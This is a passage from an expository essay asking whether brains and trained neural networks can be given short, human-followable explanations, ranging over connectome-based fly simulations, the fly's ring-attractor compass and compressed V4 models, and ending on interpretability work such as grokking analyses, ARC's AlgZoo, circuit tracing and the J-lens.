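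Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who maps the connections in pieces of brain, accepts this. His laboratory cuts brain tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick, photographs them with an electron microscope, and uses neural networks to trace each cell from slice to slice. A full map of a mouse's brain would take up about two exabytes, or two billion gigabytes. When Grigori Guitchounts asked him for Nautilus whether a complete connectome would lead to a full understanding of the brain, he said no. He compared the brain to New York City, where people can get all the data they want, but too much happens at once for anyone to say that they now understand it. Lichtman thinks neuroscientists should describe the brain first and get their hypotheses from the description, as astronomers do with a telescope.

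People do understand New York in some ways. A planner can predict what will happen to traffic if a bridge closes, and a newcomer can learn the street grid in a minute. The comparison is good evidence that nobody will understand everything about a brain at once, but it doesn't show how much of a brain might have short explanations like these.

The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some idea of what a full wiring diagram can do. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connections of its 302 neurons in 1986. The map had already helped other researchers explain why a worm backs away when something touches its head. They picked out likely neurons from the map, killed these one at a time with a laser, and found a short chain from touch receptors through a few intermediate neurons to the motor neurons. The map has not been enough to explain many other behaviours. It doesn't give the strength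 of a connection or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one with light and measured the effect on others, across more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what they expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't connected to.

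So a wiring diagram is not yet a copy of a working brain, and it isn't an explanation either, as Jonas and Kording found when they studied a chip.

### Simulating a fly

The fruit fly's brain is about 400 times larger than the worm's nervous system, and scientists have used its connectome to build working simulations. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron alike. Its voltage *V* follows

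*τ* d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *g*

This means the voltage drifts back towards its resting value *V*₀, at a pace set by *τ*, unless the input *g* pushes it away. If *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it raises or lowers *g* in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses. Whether *g* rises or falls depends on which chemical the neuron is likely to release. The simulation leaves out differences in shape between cells, the slower chemical signals that mattered in the worm, and any activity neurons have without input.

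Despite this, the simulation predicted feeding well. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons respond and which ones a fly needs in order to start eating. They also used it to find neurons that would make a fly extend its mouthparts, then tested the predictions by activating those neurons with light in real flies. Another simulated circuit correctly described how flies groom their antennae. Feeding and grooming both use short paths from a sense to a movement, like the worm's reflex. The wiring may matter less for behaviours that depend on hunger, memory or mood.

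Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a connectome to build a network with the real wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They didn't know how strong the connections were or how quickly each cell responds, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion. Although they used no recordings of neurons, the activity of the simulated cells agreed with experimental results from 26 studies. The network's parts correspond to real cells, so it gives scientists more mechanistic understanding than Wang's model does. The result also suggests that knowing a circuit's function can make up for some of the information missing from its wiring diagram.

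### Experiments on a copy

No one can hold either fly simulation in mind, and running one doesn't explain the fly any more than watching a fly does. But researchers can do experiments on a simulation that they can't do on the animal. They can record every neuron at once, silence one, undo the damage and repeat the test under exactly the same conditions. A brain of 125,000 neurons has nearly 8 billion possible pairs of them. Nobody could silence each pair in real flies, but researchers can simulate silencing the most promising ones and give biologists a short list to check.

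The same is true of predictive models that don't copy the brain's parts. Wang and colleagues had 14 scans of the MICrONS mouse, with an average of 42 minutes of recordings each, made before its brain was imaged with an electron microscope. Scientists can keep showing new pictures to their model of its neurons and compare the model's predictions with the wiring of the same neurons. They have to treat each prediction as a hypothesis, because the model captures only part of what the neurons did. Because the mouse is dead, they can test a general claim about the cortex only in other mice, and can never check a prediction about one of this mouse's own neurons.

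## How far have compact explanations of neural circuits got?

The simulations of the fly copy its wiring but don't provide a short account of what the wiring does. Neuroscientists do have a short account of one part of the fly's brain, which keeps track of the direction the fly is facing. They had worked out most of it for rats before anyone recorded the fly's neurons tracking its direction.

### The fly's compass

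Rats have neurons that fire most when the head points in a particular direction, and these neurons keep working in the dark. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1994), in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, explained them with what they called simple ingredients. In their model, the neurons are arranged in a ring, one for each direction, and each excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round. A group of active neighbours therefore keeps itself going and silences the rest of the ring, leaving a single bump of activity whose position represents the animal's heading. When the animal turns, extra neurons that respond to turning push the bump round the ring, and it stays in its new position when the animal stops. Neuroscientists call this circuit a ring attractor.

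Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the idea as one equation. If neuron *j* stands for direction *θ*ⱼ, its input *h*ⱼ follows

*τ* d*h*ⱼ/d*t* = −*h*ⱼ + (1/*N*) Σₖ [*J*ᵢ + *J*ₑ cos(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₖ) + *v* sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₖ)] *φ*(*h*ₖ) + *c*

*N* is the number of neurons, *τ* sets how fast they respond, and *c* is a constant input. The function *φ* gives a neuron's output, which is zero when its input is negative. *J*ᵢ is negative and inhibits the whole ring equally. The cosine term excites neurons with similar directions and inhibits those with opposite ones. The sine term depends on *v*, the speed of turning. It strengthens one side of the bump and weakens the other, so the bump moves. In a very large ring, it follows from the equation that the bump's position *ψ* changes at a rate of

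d*ψ*/d*t* = *v*/(*τJ*ₑ)

The bump therefore moves twice as fast when the animal turns twice as fast. Someone who has never seen the equation can still work out which way the bump will move, so the theory is intelligible in de Regt's sense.

Theorists could not check the wiring in rats, and according to Noorman and colleagues, nobody has yet been able to measure the connections between these neurons in any mammal. The evidence came from flies, in Seelig and Jayaraman's *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015). They held flies by the head under a microscope while the flies walked on a ball surrounded by a virtual scene. They recorded from neurons in the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body and saw a bump of activity move round it as the fly turned. The bump followed landmarks when there were any and the fly's own movements in the dark, and it persisted when the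 fly had neither to go by.

Two papers from 2017 identified the neurons that move the bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how they carry signals about the fly's turns into the ring. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* reports that separate neurons shift the bump clockwise and anticlockwise. The fly's compass needed these neurons to track its heading in the dark, and stimulating them moved the bump predictably. These experiments are stronger evidence than the recordings alone, because a bump could follow the fly's turns for some other reason. The wiring also agrees with the theory, since the shifting neurons receive input from the compass neurons and send signals back to them.

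In one respect the fly's circuit did not match the theory, since it has far fewer groups of neurons than theorists thought an accurate ring would need. In a small ring, the bump should settle into a few favoured positions. It would then drift whenever the fly stopped, fail to register slow turns, and move faster in some parts of the ring than in others. Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in flies walking on a ball in darkness. Some flies' compasses were less accurate than others', perhaps partly because of the ball, but in several flies the bump followed turns smoothly and hardly drifted.

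They then showed mathematically that a small ring can work this well if its connections have the right strength. After a small sideways push, the bump will stay in its new place only if the excitation it feeds back exactly replaces what leaks away. In the equation above, this requires

*J*ₑ = *N* / Σ sin²(*θ*ₖ − *ψ*)

where the sum includes only the active neurons. Take six neurons spaced 60 degrees apart. If two are active, each 30 degrees from the centre of the bump, the sum is ¼ + ¼ and *J*ₑ must be 12. With three active neurons it must be 4, and with four it must be 2.4. These are the three values that Noorman and colleagues give for a ring of six. At values in between, such as 6 or 3, the bump drifts to favoured directions. A small ring is therefore accurate only if its connections are finely tuned, and it is more sensitive to noise than a large one. The short account of the compass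 was right about how the circuit works, but it took thirty years and more mathematics to explain how so few neurons could be enough.

### Shrinking a model of area V4

Researchers had no comparable theory to test for area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex, which lies partway between the areas that first receive signals from the eyes and those that respond to whole objects. V4 neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. A model with a single filter, a small pattern of weights that a computer compares with the image, works for many neurons nearer the eye but fails in V4. Large networks do better, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, had already tried compressing them to make them easier to interpret. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, compressed a network much further.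 They trained it to predict V4 neurons using 60 million parameters, then shrank it to models with 5,000 times fewer parameters.

For their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues recorded from three monkeys, each with 96 electrodes in V4. The monkeys kept their eyes on a dot while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. A typical session had about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. The large model averaged the predictions of an ensemble of networks that differed in their random starting weights. Before some sessions, the team ran the ensemble on 500,000 photographs and picked those for which the networks' predictions differed most, because the earlier data had left the responses to them uncertain. They then showed these photographs to the monkey and trained the ensemble on the responses. After 44 sessions and about 78,000 pictures,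 the ensemble explained 60% of the explainable variance of the typical neuron, compared with 45% for the best network trained to recognise objects.

The team then used distillation, training a much smaller network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions of each neuron's response to 12 million photographs. They pruned this network by removing the filters that contributed least and retraining the rest, and stopped when it was 5% less accurate than the ensemble. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron. The typical model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble, and explained 55% of the explainable variance.

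This counts against Chirimuuta's assumption that an accurate model of a very nonlinear system has to be complicated. But the team still needed a complicated model, the ensemble, to supply millions of extra examples. When they trained the small network directly on the monkeys' responses, it explained only 11%, because it fitted chance patterns in the limited data.

The figure of 5,000 also comes from comparing a model of one neuron with a model of them all. The preprint compares about 23,000 pairs of compact models, which implies that there were about 215 models. Together these would have roughly 2.6 million parameters, only about 23 times fewer than the ensemble. The team partly addressed this by building a single model in which all the neurons share the filters in the first three layers. With ten filters in each of those layers, it predicted the neurons' responses better than the best object-recognition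 network, and going beyond about 50 filters per layer made little further difference.

Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models on the monkeys. For each of 78 neurons, they searched 500,000 photographs for the one that the model predicted would make the neuron fire most. In a later session, these photographs drove the neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as ordinary ones. The team also made changes to photographs, hardly noticeable to people, that the models predicted would raise or lower a neuron's response. Those meant to raise it did so by 84% on average, and those meant to lower it did so by 33%. The models were less reliable for images designed from scratch, which drove the neurons about as strongly as the best photographs, although the models had predicted a stronger response.

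### A neuron that responds to dots

A typical compact model still has about 10,000 parameters. No one could relate that many to one another, since people struggle with five variables. But people can learn a pattern in how the models work.

Cowley and colleagues found that the early layers of different models contain similar filters, which pick out simple features such as edges and colours. Each model then has what the team calls a consolidation step, where it combines many of these features into a few in its own way. If real neurons work like this, many V4 neurons could draw on the same earlier cells and differ only in how they combine those cells' signals, so each V4 neuron wouldn't need its own chain of specialised cells leading back to the eye.

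The team examined this step in a model of a neuron that responds strongly to small dots. The model has no filter shaped like a dot. When the team disabled the third-layer filters one after another, the model began to lose its preference for small dots only after about 40 of the 54 were disabled. Among the filters that mattered most, four each respond to one of a dot's curved corners, and two respond to long edges and inhibit the output.

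To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each corner filter adds 1 to the total at its predicted location for the dot's centre. With a small dot, the four predicted locations coincide, so the total there is 4. A small dot has no long edges, so the inhibition subtracts only 0.5, leaving 3.5. With a large dot, the corners are far apart, so the four predicted locations differ and the total at each is only 1. The large dot's long edges cause an inhibition of 1.5, which brings the output down to zero. A tiny dot hardly activates the corner filters.

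Anyone can follow this explanation and use it to make predictions. For example, silencing the cells that respond to long edges should make the neuron respond more to large dots. Cowley told NPR that the dot neurons interested the team because primates are very drawn to eyes (*Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, Michigan Public, 2026).

So far, the explanation applies only to the model. The team confirmed that V4 has real neurons that respond to dots, but nobody has traced their connections to see whether they receive signals from corner and edge cells as the model neuron does. The team describes the mechanism as a hypothesis that others can test. It also explains only one model neuron's preference for dots of a certain size, and the compact models typically fail to capture almost half of what their neurons do.

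The published paper also reports strong compression for models of V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and IT, a late stage of visual processing whose neurons can respond to whole objects. The result for IT is more surprising because its neurons seem to do something much more complicated. However, someone would still have to find a pattern in those small models that people can follow, as the team did for the dot neuron.

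### Tiny networks that predict choices

Psychologists have short models of how animals and people learn from rewards, but these have tended to be too simple, and researchers revise them by hand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead found models by training networks small enough to inspect, often with only one to four units.

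In one task, a monkey chose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point these odds swapped without warning. Before each choice, the network received the monkey's last choice and its result, updated its units, and predicted how likely the monkey was to choose each option. The researchers trained a separate network on each animal's choices and tested it on choices they had left out. They did the same with other tasks and with mice and rats. In every set of animal data, the best network predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 standard models they tried. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and the most difficult animal task needed four.

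The networks are small in a particular sense. One with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable numbers, while the standard models have between 2 and 10. By description length, then, the networks are larger. But the adjustable numbers stay fixed once training is over, and only the units change from one choice to the next. With one unit, a single number sums up everything in the animal's past that affects its next choice. The researchers could therefore draw the network's whole behaviour on one graph. Along the bottom they put the animal's current preference,

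*L* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two choices. At *L* = 0 the animal is indifferent, and at *L* = 2 it picks the first option 88% of the time. The height of the graph shows how much *L* changes after each trial. There are four curves, because the animal can choose either option and get a reward or not.

A person can read the animal's strategy from these curves. In one monkey, failures moved the preference back towards indifference, as in a standard model of animals learning each option's value from its rewards. But the curves bent where the standard model has straight lines, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

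In two-unit networks, Ji-An and colleagues also found that the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as psychologists expected. Suppose a monkey values one option at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the first repeatedly goes unrewarded. Under the usual rule, its value will sink below 0.2 and the monkey will come to prefer the other option. Under the new rule, its value will sink only to 0.2 and the monkey will end up indifferent. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to the standard model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This was a short correction to a theory that people already knew how to use, much like the one Binz and colleagues found with Centaur's help.

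The best networks for human choices were larger, with 5 to 20 units, although the tasks also had more options or more complicated rewards. Twenty changing quantities are too many to plot on one graph, so the researchers summarised these networks with simpler equations. Each person had also made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network. The team therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices and distilled it into a small one for each person, so here too they needed a large model to get the small ones.

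These networks describe strategies, and their units don't stand for neurons. *Recurrent neural network dynamics may not purely reflect cognitive strategies*, a commentary on the work, suggests that a network may predict better partly because it also picks up changes in how engaged an animal is. A monkey that is losing interest may choose carelessly for a while, and a network that detects this will predict its choices well without revealing anything about how the monkey learns. Ji-An and colleagues tested their method on simulated animals whose strategies they knew, and the networks recovered those strategies. This shows that the method can find a strategy when there is one, but it doesn't settle the commentary's question, because the simulated animals never lost interest.

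### One rhythm from many circuits

A cluster of 26 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the muscles of a crab's stomach, and about a third of these neurons produce a steady pattern called the pyloric rhythm. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes how this rhythm arises. One neuron fires in bursts by itself, and two others that are electrically connected to it always fire with it. Together they inhibit the rest of the circuit. When the burst ends, the inhibited neurons rebound and fire in turn, first one called LP and then a group called PY, before the cycle repeats. The order depends on how strongly each neuron is inhibited and on the currents through its own membrane.

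Neuroscientists worked out the wiring behind this short explanation by recording from individual cells and deleting them. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested whether each connection and each membrane current also had roughly one right strength. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, with different strengths in each. Versions with very different strengths produced almost the same rhythm, which biologists call degeneracy.

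Later models show the same thing. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simulated circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a neural network to search for every combination of values for 31 parameters that fits a recording, because researchers who settle on one good combination may miss many others.

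Degeneracy makes it harder to explain a circuit by measuring it, because measurements of every current in one crab might not apply to the next. But it also makes a short explanation more plausible. If the exact strengths of the currents can vary so much without changing the rhythm, then on Strevens's view an explanation of the rhythm should omit them. That leaves the account of bursting, inhibition and rebound.

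The strengths can matter again when conditions change. Suppose a circuit's rhythm depended only on the sum of two currents, which are 1 and 4 in one crab and 4 and 1 in another. The crabs would have the same rhythm. If a toxin halved the first current, the sums would be 4.5 and 3, and the rhythms would differ. Someone who knew only the short explanation couldn't predict which crab the toxin would affect more.

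Xaq Pitkow, a theoretical neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says neuroscientists should seek "a class of equivalent explanations that have some shared properties" rather than one mechanistic explanation (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition*). They would then work out what those properties are and how they relate to what the animal senses and does. The ring attractor already fits this description. A ring of six neurons tracks heading equally well with excitation of 12, 4 or 2.4, and all three versions have the same kind of wiring and a bump that can rest anywhere. If the theory is right about rats, they belong to the same class as flies, although their brains have almost nothing else in common.

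Pitkow distinguishes models that are equivalent in everything researchers have tested so far from models that are equivalent in every way, tested or not. The two crabs are equivalent in the first sense until someone gives them the toxin. His distinction doesn't determine how alike two explanations must be inside. Robinson's two diagrams of the eye-movement system belong to one class if only inputs and outputs count, but that class leaves out the mechanism. They may belong to different classes if damage to the parts also counts as a test. Neuroscientists therefore have to say which changes they want an explanation to cover before they can say which explanations are equivalent. Someone designing a drug for the crab would need a narrower class than someone who only wants to know why its stomach keeps a rhythm.

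### What the explained circuits have in common

Each of these explanations concerns something that a few quantities can describe. The fly's compass has many neurons but represents one angle. The crab's rhythm is a pattern of which cells fire when, and the monkey's choices in a simple task depend on one or two running totals. The short paths behind the worm's reflex and the fly's feeding are similarly simple.

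The compass is also easier to understand because every neuron in the ring follows the same rule, shifted by one position, so someone who understands one neuron's connections understands them all. V4 neurons have no such repetition in what they respond to, so Cowley and colleagues had to model each one separately. The models share a consolidation step, but it doesn't reveal what any particular neuron responds to, so a person would have to learn about each neuron in turn.

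It also helps to know what to look for, as Jonas and Kording suggested after studying the chip. Researchers could compare their recordings from the fly's ring with a theory that already predicted a bump and the neurons that move it. Researchers studying V4 and the choice tasks had no such theory, so they used a large network instead and then looked for ideas in a smaller one.

These cases are not a fair sample of the brain. Neuroscientists choose small circuits and simple tasks because they are easier to study, and Ji-An and colleagues say one should expect to find only a few dimensions when an animal just picks between two options. None of the circuits needs a large store of facts about the world either. A fly, for example, can keep track of its heading without knowing anything about the objects around it. These cases therefore do not refute Lillicrap and Kording's main argument.

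## Can large trained models be given explanations that people can follow?

People can follow an explanation of a few very small trained networks from input to output. For large language models, researchers can explain only some individual answers and read only part of what a model represents while it works. They call this research mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines by its search for the mechanisms by which a model works. Like neuroscientists, these researchers have done best with systems that do one simple thing.

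### A network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a network that adds numbers from 0 to 112. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The team trained the network, a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

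The team found that the network treats numbers as angles. It represents a number *a* by turning a dial through *ka*/113 of a full circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two turns. It does this for five values of *k*, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score of roughly

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. (The real network gives some values of *k* more weight than others.)

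In the earlier example of 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, so *a* + *b* − *c* is 113 and every angle is a whole number of turns. Each cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For the answer 8, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. One value of *k* would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, the answer 15 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five values, 15 scores 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

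The network never has to add *a* and *b* directly. Its first weights turn each number into sines and cosines, and its middle layers combine these using a rule that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A similar rule gives the sine, and the output weights use a third such rule to compare the result with each *c*.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. Such patterns can be by-products, as the rhythms in Jonas and Kording's chip were, so the team tested the explanation by changing the network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single value of *k*. Replacing these units' activity with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. The network did clearly worse when any of the five values of *k* was removed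 from the output, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the team removed from the hidden units the ten patterns of activity that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 (ln 113) from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The results of these experiments matched the explanation's predictions, which meets the highest of Lindsay's grades for a tool. But people can predict the network's answers without trigonometry, just by adding the numbers. The explanation is more useful for questions about the network itself, such as why it improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it used only the five values of *k*. The trigonometric method had been developing gradually since about the 1,400th pass, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy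 jumped when training, which penalised large weights, removed the answers the network had memorised earlier. The team still could not have predicted when the jump would happen. They also warned that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work, and that larger models would need automated methods.

### Similar networks with other methods

An explanation of one network may not hold for another that does the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed this. Some of the networks it studied used Nanda's method, which the paper named the clock. Others, with slightly different designs, placed the two numbers on a circle and took the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint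 is then the centre, which lies on every line. These networks also use several values of *k*, and two numbers that are opposite for one value are usually not opposite for the others.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one more abstract method. Each value of *k* rules out many answers but leaves a group of them nearly tied, as 7 and 15 were for *k* = 14. Only the right answer is in the leading group for every value of *k*. If this is right, people could use one short explanation for many networks, as the ring attractor may explain the compasses of both flies and rats, but they couldn't use it to predict how a particular network will respond to damage. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reached a similar result for other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects.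 The networks it studied all used methods from one family, but which of those methods a network learned seemed arbitrary.

Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked much harder to explain. When researchers applied the analysis that had worked for addition, the networks seemed to use every possible value of *k*, and the researchers concluded that the method was different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the choice of analysis. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With 7 hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size leaves only a few values of *k*, and shows that the network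 adds the exponents by nearly the same method as Nanda's.

As with the microprocessor, a messy analysis was only weak evidence that no short explanation existed. But here the researchers already knew which operation the network performed, and mathematicians had long known how to turn that operation into addition. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate explanations for a model that writes essays.

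### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Researchers also need a way to measure how much of a network they have explained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposed using an explanation to prove that a network is accurate, and then measuring the proof. The study used 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers.

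A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove exactly how accurate the network is by trying them all. This proof is very long, and writing it doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. But suppose the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. Then the computer can check how much more attention the network pays to each number than to each smaller one, and how well it copies each number. That takes thousands of checks instead of millions. The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee, because the computer has to assume the worst about everything it did not check.

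Gross and colleagues found this trade-off across their networks. They also counted the numbers a researcher would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour if the structure claimed by the explanation is correct. Proofs that left more of these numbers unexplained tended to be longer, and the parts of a proof that the team could not shorten seemed to match the parts of the network they did not understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A good explanation allows a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length, or a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

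The length of a proof includes the steps from the premises to the conclusion, which Friedman's and Kitcher's accounts of simplicity leave out. But it measures a computer's work, and four thousand checks are still far too many for a person. A person can follow the idea behind the proof, which is that the network attends to the largest number and copies it.

Small irregularities in a network also make it harder to prove useful guarantees. Suppose a network has a thousand of them, and each could move a score up or down by 0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the score usually moves by around 0.3 in total. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all move the score in the same direction and it changes by 10. Large networks have enormous numbers of these irregularities, so a proof might guarantee nothing useful even when the explanation is good.

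### Networks that still resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, therefore looks for good estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from early 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second-largest.

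With two numbers, *x* and then *y*, the second-largest is just the smaller one, and ten weights are enough. ARC built an ideal version by hand. It has two hidden units, and after both numbers have gone in they hold

*A* = max(0, *y* − *x*) and *B* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

If *A* is above zero, *y* is larger and the network chooses the first position. If *B* is above zero, it chooses the second. The trained network does almost the same thing and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists.

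ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to test whether it fully understands a network. Each fact about the weights that an explanation relies on, and that could have been otherwise, adds bits to a total. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total for the explanation of the ten-weight network is about 40 bits. ARC counts an explanation as full if its total is no more than the information that training needed to pick out the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

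The version for three numbers has 32 weights and gets 98.5% of lists right, and ARC thinks it more or less understands it. The next network ARC worked on seriously has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not been able to explain it fully, but it has worked out what some of the 16 hidden units do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more build on these two, and the remaining 11 have denser connections and are harder to interpret. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, that network needs 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units don't match any of them.

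The weights of this network would fit on a single page, so it has the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording worried trained networks lack. Yet researchers who study it still can't say how it works. Little had changed by August 2026, when Jacob Hilton of ARC said in a talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), that networks of this size "can be remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

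ARC's standard is more demanding than Khalifa's. On Khalifa's view, someone who can explain five of the 16 units already has some understanding. ARC objects that such partial knowledge does not yet explain why the network is right 95% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

### Tracing one answer in a large model

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Nobody has tried to explain every weight of a large language model. The researchers used a method they call circuit tracing. They trained a second set of units, called features, to imitate parts of the model with only a few active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a single prompt, they then drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which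 others, and removed the links that mattered least. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes such graphs as circuit diagrams of specific computations.

When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, which then answered Sacramento. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

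Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean they could explain a quarter of what the model does, because they chose the prompts themselves, mostly short ones, and said that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, which in some cases is the most interesting part. Each graph explains a single answer, so a researcher has to compare many of them before claiming that the model usually finds capitals this way.

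### Training a model to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the model simpler instead of improving the tools for studying it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which left far fewer paths for a person to follow. For each of twenty simple tasks, the team then removed every unit the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in the same way in ordinary models of similar ability.

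In one task, the model had to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One unit in the model's first layer is active for any quotation mark, and another shows whether the mark is single or double. In a much later layer, an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies what the second unit shows. The model then outputs a matching mark. Most people can hold all of this in mind after reading it once.

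In another task, the model must track how many brackets are open. The team found that it does this by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model miscount. When they tested this, it did. They could predict the error from the explanation without running the model, which is what de Regt requires of an intelligible theory.

Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. A company that has spent a billion dollars on training a model won't spend a hundred billion on a readable one. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models have at least thousands of times more. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports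 no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Sparse models could still help if ordinary models use the same methods, because researchers could then search the ordinary models for methods they had already found in the sparse ones. But the adding networks show that two models can do the same task differently.

### Reading the words inside a model

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a cheaper way to read part of what a large model represents. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that the activity in one layer makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. To build it, they measured how a small change in the layer's activity *h* would change the activity in the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand passages of text. The result is a table of numbers *J* for each layer. Apart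 from a rescaling step, the scores of all the words in the model's vocabulary are

scores = *WJh*

where *W* holds the weights that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into words.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions that also needed an unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of a third model.

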